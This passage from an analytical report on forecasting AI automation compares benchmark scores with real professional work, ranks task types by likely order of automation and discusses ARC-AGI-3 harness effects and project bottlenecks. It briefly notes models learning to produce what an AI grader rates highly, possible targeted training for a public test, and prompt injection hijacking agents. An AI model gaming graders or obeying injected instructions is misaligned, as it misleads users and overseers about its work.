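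These scores are closer to real work than a test suite is, because people judge the results. But the model still gets complete instructions, the necessary files and one attempt. The rate of wins and ties also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. An employer might accept a slightly weaker report one time in six, but not a report with an invented figure.

The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, gave a far lower result at almost the same time. It tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, averaging about 29 hours of work. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Much stronger agents have appeared since, so this figure is mainly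 useful for comparison with other results from that autumn.

Scores were 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests used real professional work and human judges, so automatic scoring can't explain the gap. Task length can't explain all of it either. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects were about four times longer than GDPval's tasks, but on METR's curve, such a drop would require tasks about 60 times longer. Much of the rest probably comes from the type of work. GDPval asked mostly for documents, spreadsheets and slides, while many of the freelance projects ended in a video, a 3D model or a set of files that had to fit together. A forecaster who had used either test to represent "remote work" that autumn would have been badly wrong about the other.

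The most demanding of these comparisons gave agents entire research projects. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), a team based at Princeton asked agents to answer the central questions of two papers. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have seen the answers in training or found them online. The papers' authors reviewed the results. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and additional computing power.

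The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had read the literature, set up their computing environments and run hundreds of experiments without help. But they dropped promising ideas after testing them on poor or artificial data, and they gave up their most ambitious aims within a day. When AI reviewing tools pointed out many of the same faults that the experts later found, the agents responded by adding caveats, and both finished with more than half their budgets unspent.

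Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own way of answering the question. Even so, a scorer that checked only whether the code ran and the paper had all its parts would have missed almost all of the experts' objections.

### A delay or a slower trend?

A constant gap between benchmarks and real work, like the gap between software and computer use, would only delay the trend. With a doubling time of four months, a ratio of 15 means a delay of about 16 months, and Naam's ratio of 33 means a delay of 20 months. If the gap is growing, real work falls further behind benchmarks each year.

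Commenters on Ho's article disagreed about this in 2025. One expected slower improvement on benchmarks that track economic value more closely, while Thomas Kwa of METR predicted that such benchmarks would be harder by a constant factor but improve at similar rates. The same disagreement underlies *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, where Hanania uses Naam's chart to dispute a critic's inference from METR's horizons and the ECI that transformative AI is close. If the gap is constant, the chart justifies pushing back the critic's forecast by less than two years.

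Naam says the gap is growing, citing OpenAI's internal 80% horizon, which rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trends would predict. Applying the earlier two-point method to OpenAI's March success rates (23% and 13% for the two task lengths) would test this claim.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
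| Implied doubling time | 5 months | 19 months |
| October 2028, at that pace | about 60 hours | 40 minutes |
| October 2028, with a constant gap and a four-month doubling time | about 140 hours | 17 hours |

The 80% figures support Naam, but at 50% the horizon at work grew almost as fast as METR's, and the gap widened by less than a third in seven months. The 50% column is the better evidence, because the 80% column depends on extrapolating to tasks much shorter than those in either group.

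The jobs themselves may have changed, and neither column can rule that out. If October's jobs were as hard for agents as March jobs of twice the length, the true doubling time at 50% would be just under three months, faster than the benchmark trend. If they were somewhat easier, it could be eight months. To remove this uncertainty, OpenAI would have to keep a sample of jobs and give the same ones to each new model.

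METR's studies slightly favour a constant gap. In its original paper, agents did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. The merge study seems to point to a widening gap, since the share of changes that maintainers would accept rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the automatic score. METR considers this finding shaky, and it may partly be an effect of the S-shaped curve. If the gap in horizon stayed threefold, a rise from 27% to 50% in the automatic score would go with a rise from about 12% to 26% in the merge rate, so the difference would grow from about 15 points to about 24.

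At 50% success, these results for well-described work in software and AI research fit a delay of one to two years behind the benchmark better than a widening gap. The doubling time is perhaps a month longer than the benchmark's. At 80% success, real work could still follow either a delay or a much slower trend, and the two projections differ by a factor of about 26 after two years.

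## Which kinds of task are likely to be reached first?

Forecasters can extend a trend only for work that someone has measured. For other work, they have to examine what makes it easy or hard for AI.

Margondai and colleagues reviewed the tests on which AI systems had already overtaken human experts and found that the tasks were bounded, well specified and easy to evaluate. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, experts scored 65% and the best model scored 39% in late 2023. About a year later, leading models were ahead of the experts. But some of this pattern comes from how people build tests. Naam points out that researchers who need a program to mark the answers tend to choose tasks with clear-cut answers, so AI has had far fewer chances to overtake experts at other kinds of task.

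### Six features that make a task easier

How quickly and cheaply a task can be checked probably matters most, because reinforcement learning depends on such checks. If a test takes one minute, a model could get feedback more than 500,000 times a year, even if it made its attempts one after another. It could get feedback only four times a year on research directions that each take three months to evaluate.

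Checks also have to be accurate. Suppose a model succeeds in 5 of 100 attempts, and a grader passes all five successes but also a tenth of the failures. Training then rewards five good answers and nine or ten bad ones. If the grader's mistakes are random, they mostly cancel out over many attempts and only slow the training down. But if the bad answers all pass for the same reason, such as a confident tone, the model learns to sound confident. This fits Mowshowitz's complaint that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

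Plentiful training data helps because language models learn little from each example. Children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age thirteen, according to Margondai and colleagues, while language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. Programmers have published enormous amounts of code and discussions of what went wrong, but hardly anyone publishes a transcript of a difficult meeting with an employee.

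A task is also easier if failed attempts cost little, since a model can then make many of them. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper for smaller budgets and the person for larger ones. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% speedup, though this estimate is very uncertain. They said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. METR then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, and the two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, found real speedups of about 1% and 1.5%.

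A verifiable task can still give slow, expensive and unreliable feedback. Anyone can check a speedrun with a clock, but each check requires training a model, and the times vary from run to run. This may help explain why agents did worse than one might have expected. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to have made progress until METR checked carefully and found that the apparent gains were random noise.

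Short tasks give AI systems fewer chances to make mistakes. Stanford's 2025 AI Index reported that on RE-Bench, top agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours. Some short tasks have also been hard for AI systems, though. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 took people a median of 2.2 minutes, and leading systems scored under 5% on them when the test came out in 2025.

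Tasks that need little local knowledge, such as a company's unwritten habits or the history of its code, are also likely to be reached sooner. Developers can't train a model on this knowledge because it is private and differs from company to company. Employers can help agents acquire it without waiting for a better model, by giving them more documents or letting them keep notes from one job to the next.

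Finally, tasks are easier for AI systems if they involve no physical action. Robots practise slowly, and there is far less data on how hands move than on how people write. METR puts the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

A short programming exercise has all six features and renovating a kitchen has almost none, so neither shows which feature matters most. Creative writing is more informative because it lacks only one, a good way to check the result. Models have read vast amounts of it, a bad draft does almost no harm, a person can write a short story fairly quickly, and the work isn't physical and requires little local knowledge. Yet in *AI #196*, Mowshowitz says AI systems are still "remarkably bad" at writing. He is applying a critic's standard, whereas experienced workers in the MIT study of text tasks judged most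 answers acceptable without edits. The lack of a good check may therefore delay excellent writing much more than passable writing.

### Erdil's case for starting from difficulty

Most of these features describe what is easy for current training methods, and methods change. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) gives several examples of forecasters who didn't anticipate such changes. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over. They expected computers to do best at problems with measurable criteria for success, because a programmer had to write rules for every contingency. Deep learning removed the need for such rules. Economists then described AI as a "prediction machine", which fit the systems of the mid-2010s but not the chatbots and image generators that followed. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI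 could do didn't include answering questions, programming or mathematics.

Frey and Osborne's criterion sounds almost the same as checkability, but they had a different reason for it. They thought programmers needed clear criteria to write the rules, whereas developers now need them to reward good attempts. If developers learn to train models well on work that is hard to check, checkability will also stop being a good predictor.

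Erdil also criticises the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu took the 20% of US work, measured by wages, that language models could affect and assumed that automating 23% of it would be profitable, which makes 4.6% of all work. He then assumed a cost saving of about 15% on that work. Erdil considers this reasonable for a better version of the language models of the time, but objects that the 20% would not stay fixed for a decade.

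For tasks that AI can't do at all, Erdil suggests asking what resources the human brain needs to do them. He puts the brain's computing power at about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so an adult's learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, and the largest AI training runs passed that level around 2023. Developers also have enough data for most tasks, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, which evolution produced using at most 10⁴⁵ operations.

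Erdil uses this to estimate a rough probability of human-level AI by 2030. Developers had already used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations in total, and he expected that total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. If the right algorithm is equally likely to be found at any power of ten between the total at the time and 10⁴⁵, the chance of finding it by 2030 is at most 20%, because the growth covers three of at least 15 remaining powers of ten. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model. He thinks the real chance is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

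The argument also suggests that AI should reach human level first on tasks where it has more data than people do and where the brain's algorithms are least refined. Evolution has had far longer to improve sight and movement than scientific reasoning, so Erdil expected science to be automated relatively early. By contrast, a well-known 2023 study had treated the need for scientific skills as a sign that a job would be less affected by language models.

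Mathematics has since progressed as Erdil expected. According to Mowshowitz, Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem, and Anthropic has used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This is only weak evidence for preferring Erdil's method to the six features, because mathematics is also unusually easy to check, so both approaches would have predicted that AI would reach it early.

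Reasoning from difficulty works best for broad comparisons, such as between science and housework. A forecaster can't use it to predict whether AI will master tax returns before contract review, since the brain has no specially evolved algorithm for either. Erdil himself thinks extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level.

### METR's tests of judgment

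Judgment tasks should be reached late if ease of checking matters as much as it seems to. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included some that are relevant to AI research, and Newsroom America describes two. In the evaluation-design task mentioned earlier, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

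The philosophy task isolates judgment better, because the model only has to tell good work from bad. A model that does this poorly will probably also have trouble choosing the best of its own ideas.

Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models from a year ago were "clearly below the bar". If a design can clear the bar without being useful, this is compatible with the finding that no design was useful.

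For a forecaster, the improvement over the year matters more than the current level, but two verbal grades are hard to extrapolate from. Counting useful designs wouldn't help much yet, because if METR's staff rated 20 designs and found none useful, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. Larger samples would take a lot of time, since skilled people have to read every design. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

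### Turning "AI research" into sixty tasks

Designing evaluations is only one part of AI research, and a forecast for the whole field would hide the differences between the parts. O\*NET is too coarse to show these differences. Its closest entry, for computer and information research scientists, has 15 tasks, and the first is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI therefore wrote its own list of more than sixty tasks, in six categories that follow the research cycle. One category, "Run", covers monitoring training runs, keeping large computer clusters working, and keeping the user-facing service stable. Epoch AI's researchers then rated how far current AI automates each task, on their scale from 0 to 5.

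A list like this breaks a vague question into many specific ones. A forecaster can score every task on the six features, predict which tasks will reach a rating of 4 first, and compare the predictions with the ratings a year later. With sixty tasks, a few lucky guesses wouldn't decide the result. Epoch AI also suggests tracking the share of tasks that AI has automated. If that share rose from 10% to 25% in a year, forecasters could use the list to see which tasks made up the increase and whether any of them required judgment.

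Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective, and a simple count of tasks gives writing a memo the same weight as deciding what to train. An automated laboratory might not need the memo, because AI systems could share their findings in other ways, and it might need tasks that no human researcher does now. The list is also slightly circular, because Epoch AI split a task wherever AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times, so the list already reflects its researchers' views about the order of automation.

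### Why did communication beat serving code?

OpenAI's results seem to contradict the idea that AI systems will reach checkable tasks first. A program can test code much more easily than it can judge a message to colleagues. Yet OpenAI's agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, according to TechRadar, and OpenAI reports a success rate of only 25% for writing inference and serving code.

Length could explain a good part of the difference. On the curve fitted earlier to OpenAI's October results, with a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and a slope b of 0.46, the task length t that goes with a success rate P is

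t = 2.2 × 2^(−ln(P/(1 − P))/0.46)

On the curve, a success rate of 69% corresponds to tasks of about 40 minutes, and a rate of 25% to tasks of about 11.5 hours. Forty minutes is believable for a progress report, but 11.5 hours seems long for a typical coding job that a researcher hands over. If the typical job takes four hours, the curve predicts a success rate of 40%, and task length explains about two thirds of the 44-point gap between the two rates. This estimate is rough because the curve is based on so little data.

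Researchers' choices about which jobs to delegate may have widened the gap. They can easily write a delicate message themselves and leave routine summaries to an agent. Serving code takes much longer to write, so they may hand over hard jobs along with the easy ones. OpenAI could test this by giving agents a random sample of both kinds of job, including ones that staff would normally keep.

OpenAI's AI classifier may also have missed some quality standards for communication. A summary can do what the researcher asked and still leave out the result its readers most needed, while a similar fault in serving code may crash the program. If agents were no better at communication than at serving code, the classifier would have had to pass 59% of the bad communication work, which seems too high. If the true success rate for communication was 50%, the classifier would have had to pass 38% of the bad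 work, which is easier to believe given the staff's complaints about "AI slop".

Serving code is also harder to check than most code. A simple test on one machine is easy, but checking that a program stays fast and stable for many thousands of users requires running it on expensive hardware under a realistic load. Writing serving code also takes knowledge of the company's own systems, whereas an agent writing up an experiment it has just run already has most of the facts it needs. A mistake in serving code could cut off customers. The difficulty of checking, the need for local knowledge and the harm a mistake could do, together with the length of the task, probably account for most of the gap.

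However, this explanation came after the result, and a forecaster with six features to choose from can explain almost any result. A fairer test would be to score every task on Epoch AI's list for these features now and see how well the scores predict the next set of ratings.

### Does skill spread from checkable work?

How soon AI can do tasks that require judgment depends partly on how far the skills models learn from mathematics and programming carry over. Some of these skills should carry over, because proving a theorem and planning an experiment both involve keeping several constraints in mind, noticing contradictions and abandoning approaches that aren't working.

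Some skill seems to spread from tasks that a program can check to other kinds of work. Models improved on METR's evaluation-design task while reinforcement learning was driving gains in coding and mathematics. Scores also rose quickly on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, which human experts judge. But neither result shows that the gains came from training on checkable tasks, because models improved in other ways over the same period, and developers can also use human or AI graders to train a model directly on work that no program can check.

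Mowshowitz's experience with GPT-6.2 Astra is evidence against full transfer. He had thought models no longer had trouble working out what the user wanted, so at least in his view, a new model got better at hard problems but worse at this. He doesn't know how OpenAI trained the model, though.

A developer could test transfer directly by taking two copies of a model and training one further on only mathematics and code. Experts would compare research proposals from the two copies without knowing which copy wrote each one. If they clearly preferred the proposals from the copy with extra training, much of the skill would have transferred to writing research proposals.

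The evidence so far best fits partial transfer. Models' judgment seems to improve as they get better at checkable work, but probably more slowly, and it can get worse in a particular release.

### A projected order

In this section, a kind of task counts as reached when a system anyone can buy completes four out of five ordinary day-long jobs of that kind without help, to a standard the recipient accepts, and for less than it would cost to pay a person.

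| Place | Kind of work | Confidence in its place | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Programming, mathematics and data work with thorough tests | High | Models stop improving on new tests that developers can't train for |
| 2 | Reports and analyses based on supplied material | Fairly high for passable work, low for excellent work | Readers reject many of the reports that graders passed |
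| 3 | Long jobs in ordinary office software | Low | Agents still finish almost none of the jobs that take over two hours |
| 4 | Engineering inside a company's own large systems | Low | OpenAI's success rate for serving code catches up with its rate for communication |
| 5 | Choosing research directions and designing evaluations | Fairly high that it comes after the first four | METR's staff start to use evaluations that AI designed |
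| 6 | Physical work in unfamiliar homes and workplaces | Low compared with place 5, fairly high compared with the rest | Robots complete most chores in homes they have never been in |

Tasks with thorough tests come first because they have the best training signal and agents can keep trying until the tests pass. Writing reports from supplied material could come earlier if readers aren't demanding, since models already have the facts and plenty of examples.

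Places 3 and 4 could easily be swapped. Developers can build practice versions of email and spreadsheet programs and automatically check whether an expense claim ended up correct, but they can't do this for every company's private systems. But agents today are much better at code than at operating office software, and companies are likely to spend more on automating engineers' work than on automating expense claims.

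Within each row, AI will reach jobs later if a single mistake does serious damage, because those jobs require a much higher success rate. METR's time horizons are a poor guide to these jobs. METR, as quoted by Witkin, says that very few of its original tasks penalize mistakes and few require an agent to use a limited resource efficiently.

The order of the last two, scientific judgment and physical skill, is little better than a guess. Erdil's argument puts scientific judgment first, and robots' 12% success rate on household tasks also suggests that order. But anyone can see whether a robot has loaded the dishwasher, so a developer with a realistic enough simulator could train robots by reinforcement learning on a huge scale. Nobody has a comparable way to check a research direction. It may also be hard to tell when AI has acquired scientific judgment, because researchers who follow its advice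 could need months or years to find out whether it was good.

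## Will the gaps close, or will weak spots hold back whole projects?

Most projects need all their parts, so the work that AI systems learn to do last matters more than its share of a job suggests. If agents can run experiments and write up the results but can't decide which experiments are worth running, a person still has to choose them. Even people who agree about how uneven AI is today disagree about how long such gaps will last.

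### Pueyo's blob and Mollick's bottlenecks

The writer Tomas Pueyo drew a widely shared sketch of the gaps closing. As The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence* describes it, a circle represents everything people can do, and an irregular blob represents what AI can do. The blob starts small, grows spikes that stick out of the circle, and eventually covers the whole circle. The blob is still jagged at the end, but even its lowest points are beyond human level.

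The case for this picture is that human ability stays roughly fixed while AI ability grows quickly. An AI system could be much worse at running a shop than at proving theorems and still run the shop better than any person. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months in two fields, the field where it is 50 times shorter is only about two years behind. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner reports hearing a related argument that once AI can do AI research, it will fix whatever it is still bad at. Even if AI only made human researchers several times faster, they might remove its weaknesses much sooner.

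Mollick replies in One Useful Thing that AI could become superhuman at many things without ever being able to do everything a job requires. His main example is that language models don't learn permanently from new tasks. He cites scientists who mapped AI's abilities and found rapid gains in reading, mathematics and reasoning, but very little in memory. The data scientist Colin Fraser redrew Pueyo's blob as a star whose spikes keep getting longer while the valleys between them stay deep.

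Mollick also argues that a tiny gap can keep people involved. In one study, GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews, which combine the evidence from many medical studies. It did in two days what would normally take about 12 work-years, and it was more accurate than the human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. These limits caused less than 1% of the errors, but someone still had to deal with them. If that took even 1% of the original time, one person would need about six weeks, far longer than the AI's two days. An agent with an email account could presumably do some of this work now, so the gap was partly due to limited access.

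Other bottlenecks don't depend on AI's abilities. AI can suggest promising drugs much faster than before, but clinical trials still have to recruit patients and wait to see how they respond. Pueyo could therefore be right about abilities while Mollick is right about how long projects take.

### What one weak step does to a project

Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI speeds up 90% of the work tenfold. Those 90 days shrink to 9, the other 10 days stay as they were, and the project takes 19 days, which is about 5.3 times faster. In general,

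speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

where f is the share of the work that AI speeds up and k is how many times faster that share becomes. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI did its part a hundred times faster instead of ten, the project would take 10.9 days. It could never take less than 10, however good AI became at its own part.

A weak step also lowers the chance that agents finish a project by themselves. Suppose a project consists of launching a training run, monitoring it and writing the code to serve the finished model. With OpenAI's success rates for these three kinds of work, agents would complete the whole project unaided

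0.35 × 0.79 × 0.25 = 0.069

or about 7% of the time. This assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. If the same projects tended to be easy at every step, the figure could be as high as 25%, the rate for the weakest step. Agents might also recover from a failure at one step, which the calculation doesn't allow for.

The next table shows how much it would help if a person took over one step and always got it right.

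| Step the person does | Chance of finishing the project |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Monitoring the run | 9% |
| Launching the run | 20% |
| Writing the serving code | 28% |

Human help with the weakest step makes success four times as likely, while help with the strongest makes little difference. But human help takes time. Suppose each step takes a person ten days and an agent one day, and a person redoes every step the agent gets wrong. The project then always gets finished, in 19 days on average instead of the 30 that people would need without agents. This is only 1.6 times faster, even though the agents work ten times as fast as people.

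Time spent checking the AI's work also reduces the speedup. In the 100-day example, if a person spent nine days on review, the project would take 28 days and the speedup would fall from 5.3 to 3.6. If there were no review and someone found a way to do the remaining ten days of human work in five, the speedup would rise to 7.1.

Agents can be very useful without finishing whole projects. Infobae reports that in an OpenAI survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. According to TechRadar, testing experimental tools now takes OpenAI's researchers one day instead of several. It adds that OpenAI's figures show more research activity but alone don't establish that science is moving faster. If other steps are holding projects back, one would expect activity to increase without science speeding up.

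### ARC-AGI-3, from 0.5% to 99.9%

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released a set of games that people could solve in minutes but the best AI systems could barely play. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper, describes the games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols so that general knowledge would help little. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them solved completely on their first attempt.

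The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a good human player. For each completed level, the basic formula is

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If the person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI gets 1% for that level. A very low total can therefore include levels that the AI completed inefficiently.

The scores rose very quickly on the foundation's minimal software, which gives every model much the same basic setup:

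| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| Before July 24 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The last score comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also reports that the same model scored 99.9% in a second harness.

The reason for the difference had emerged in July. OpenAI was puzzled that Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its recent moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also cut off the oldest moves when the record grew too long. When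 OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of cutting moves, Sol's score on the easier public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

ARC Prize's second harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves reasoning and summarises long conversations in this way. Astra scored 96.7% in this harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort. Keeping its memory evidently helped Astra more than thinking harder did. In the standard harness, Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%), perhaps because it wrote more of its thinking in the notes that the harness kept.

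The two harnesses suit different purposes. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though the scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison between the models is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. But the 99.9% better shows what the product can do, because customers can use the same memory features, which are general and contain no hints about the games.

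In ARC Prize's early tests, a harness built specially for three of the public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize therefore excluded such software from its official scores, but it predicted that developers would build the most general ideas into their own systems. OpenAI's memory features are an example of this more general software. NVIDIA has since reported that its much more elaborate agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, though this is the vendor's own figure.

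The 0.5% was partly due to software that kept erasing what the AI systems had learned, though in March a forecaster could reasonably have taken it as evidence that they lacked some basic ability to learn in unfamiliar situations. Better models also contributed to the later improvement, as the rise on the standard harness shows. With the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even once it could solve the games.

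People are still far cheaper. Astra's best run cost almost $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 each, whereas the foundation paid its testers roughly $18 for each game they attempted and solved. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

### Learning on the job

Other weaknesses have lasted much longer. Robots, for example, still fail at most household chores. Learning from experience is a more revealing example, because it requires no physical skill and matters in almost every job.

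Using a language model normally doesn't change its weights, the numbers that training sets. Anything it learns during one job is lost when the next job starts, unless it is in the text the model reads. A developer could keep training the model on new work, but then it tends to lose older skills, a problem that Margondai and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting. AI systems also often learn slowly. The subtitle of Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* refers to teenagers learning to drive 10,000 times faster than Waymo.

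Astra learned the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 faster than most people, but the test only requires a player to remember what happened earlier in the same game. In many jobs, people rely on what they have learned over months. Toner describes a colleague who manages their research centre's finances at Georgetown University. The work is only moderately difficult intellectually, but she has to use several awkward computer systems, know which instructions are out of date, and know whom to ask for an exception and whether to phone or email them. Even a brilliant agent could be no better at this after a year than on its first day.

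Developers might solve much of this with notes, without changing how models learn. For example, an agent could list which documents are out of date and read the list before every job. Results on ARC-AGI-3 support that hope, because better record-keeping removed what looked like a deep weakness. But notes only help if the agent follows them. In YC-Bench's simulated startups, one model wrote a sensible rule and broke it on the next turn. Some skills are also hard to put into words. The Algorithmic Bridge gives the example of riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from a list of steps.

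Notes will probably capture facts about a workplace well before they can replace practised judgment. A company could measure this by comparing an agent's success on its first and hundredth jobs, with both equally difficult, and making the same comparison for a new employee. If the agent improved as much as the employee, Mollick's main example of a lasting weakness would no longer hold. Most benchmarks can't measure this improvement because agents start every task afresh.

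### Why known weaknesses attract effort

Mollick calls the one problem that holds back a whole system a *reverse salient*, a term borrowed from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electrical systems. Developers have a strong incentive to find such problems. In the three-step project, raising the success rate for serving code from 25% to 50% would double the number of finished projects, while raising the rate for monitoring from 79% to 100% would increase the number by only about a quarter.

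When a developer removes such a problem, the effect can be sudden. For over a year, AI systems could summarise a book for a presentation, but they had to build the slides by writing code, and the slides were dull. Then Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro could draw each slide as a picture with readable text. The whole product became far more useful without the summarising needing to improve much.

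Developers can also train for a public test. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* considers targeted training a plausible reason for the model's jump in score, though Anthropic hasn't explained the jump. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional game before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unusual way.

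Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad result might be an isolated lapse and that the older model also beat Opus 5 on some ARC games. Ning agreed that there were broader gains but said they were smaller. He expects interactive reasoning to progress as coding did, where developers first mastered a few well-known tests and then a much wider range of work as researchers added harder cases.

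Progress can be uneven even when a well-known gap closes, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. According to TNW, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra's overall score at launch was no higher than its predecessor's. Astra was worse than its predecessor at banking support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long texts. These results make it hard to treat ARC-AGI-3 as a measure of a general ability that improves everything else.

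People also work to keep some weak spots open. Toner points to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or message to take control of an agent that reads it. A scientist using AI with trusted colleagues has little to fear from this, but a company whose agents deal with the public has more to fear, as does an army. When one method stops working, attackers look for another, so the problem keeps changing in a way that a puzzle game does not.

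### Why new weaknesses keep appearing

The ARC tests have had three versions. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the tests, describes each new version as a response to limits revealed by progress on the previous one. The later scores for the first two versions come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

| Test | Early scores | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Below 20% for five years, until 2024 | 97.5% in July 2026 |
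| ARC-AGI-2 | Under 5% at release in 2025 | 90.4% in July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% at release in March 2026 | 62.7% in September 2026 (standard harness) |

ARC Prize looks for tasks that people can do and AI can't, so the gap at the start of each new test doesn't show that AI will always have another weakness. The speed at which the gaps close is more informative. The first gap lasted for years, the second for little more than one, and the third for about six months. Pueyo's picture has fitted better than Fraser's star, at least for short puzzles with definite answers.

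In longer work, solving one problem can expose another. When agents couldn't click the right button, nobody could tell whether they would remember an expense policy for two hours. Once they could, they got further into the task and forgot the policy. Likewise, a laboratory has little reason to worry about how well an agent chooses experiments until the agent can run them.

Reorganising work around AI can also create new weaknesses. If agents produce ten times as many experiments, a person who used to spend an hour a week deciding which results to trust might need to spend ten.

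In AI research, the weakness to watch is AI's ability to come up with new ideas, because the argument that AI will fix its own faults depends on it. OpenAI's staff still credit people with most of the central ideas behind its models, but one researcher told the company that he had "no confidence" that people would keep this advantage for long, according to Infobae. If he is right, developers may soon have far more help in closing the remaining gaps. Until then, as experiments get faster, choosing which ones to run will become a larger part of researchers' work.

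ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation, which will be much harder to score than a puzzle game. The results will favour Pueyo if test designers can find new gaps only in work that takes people weeks or months, and Mollick if they keep finding tasks that an ordinary person can do in ten minutes and the best AI can't do at all.

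## How have past projections fared, and what do current ones say about 2027 to 2029?

Whether AI will soon fix its own weaknesses depends on how much it speeds up AI research. In November 2026 several well-known forecasters concluded that the speed-up was already large. Some had expected a much smaller one only months before, which is a reason to check how earlier forecasts turned out.

### Earlier forecasts and their outcomes

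In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores for the start of 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, the test built from real software bugs. A month later METR published its seven-month doubling time, which anyone could have projected forward from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon. *AI 2027*, a scenario released by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, described how AI might become superintelligent by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The table's last row is a social media claim that Marcus quoted in May 2025.

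| Forecast | Expected | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues: SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold, start of 2026 | 54% | about 74% | Too low |
| Pimpale and colleagues: the same test with the best agents | 87% | 80.9% | Slightly too high, or a fault in the benchmark |
| METR's 2025 trend: 50% horizon in February 2026 | 3.3 hours | about 12 hours (5–66) | Too slow |
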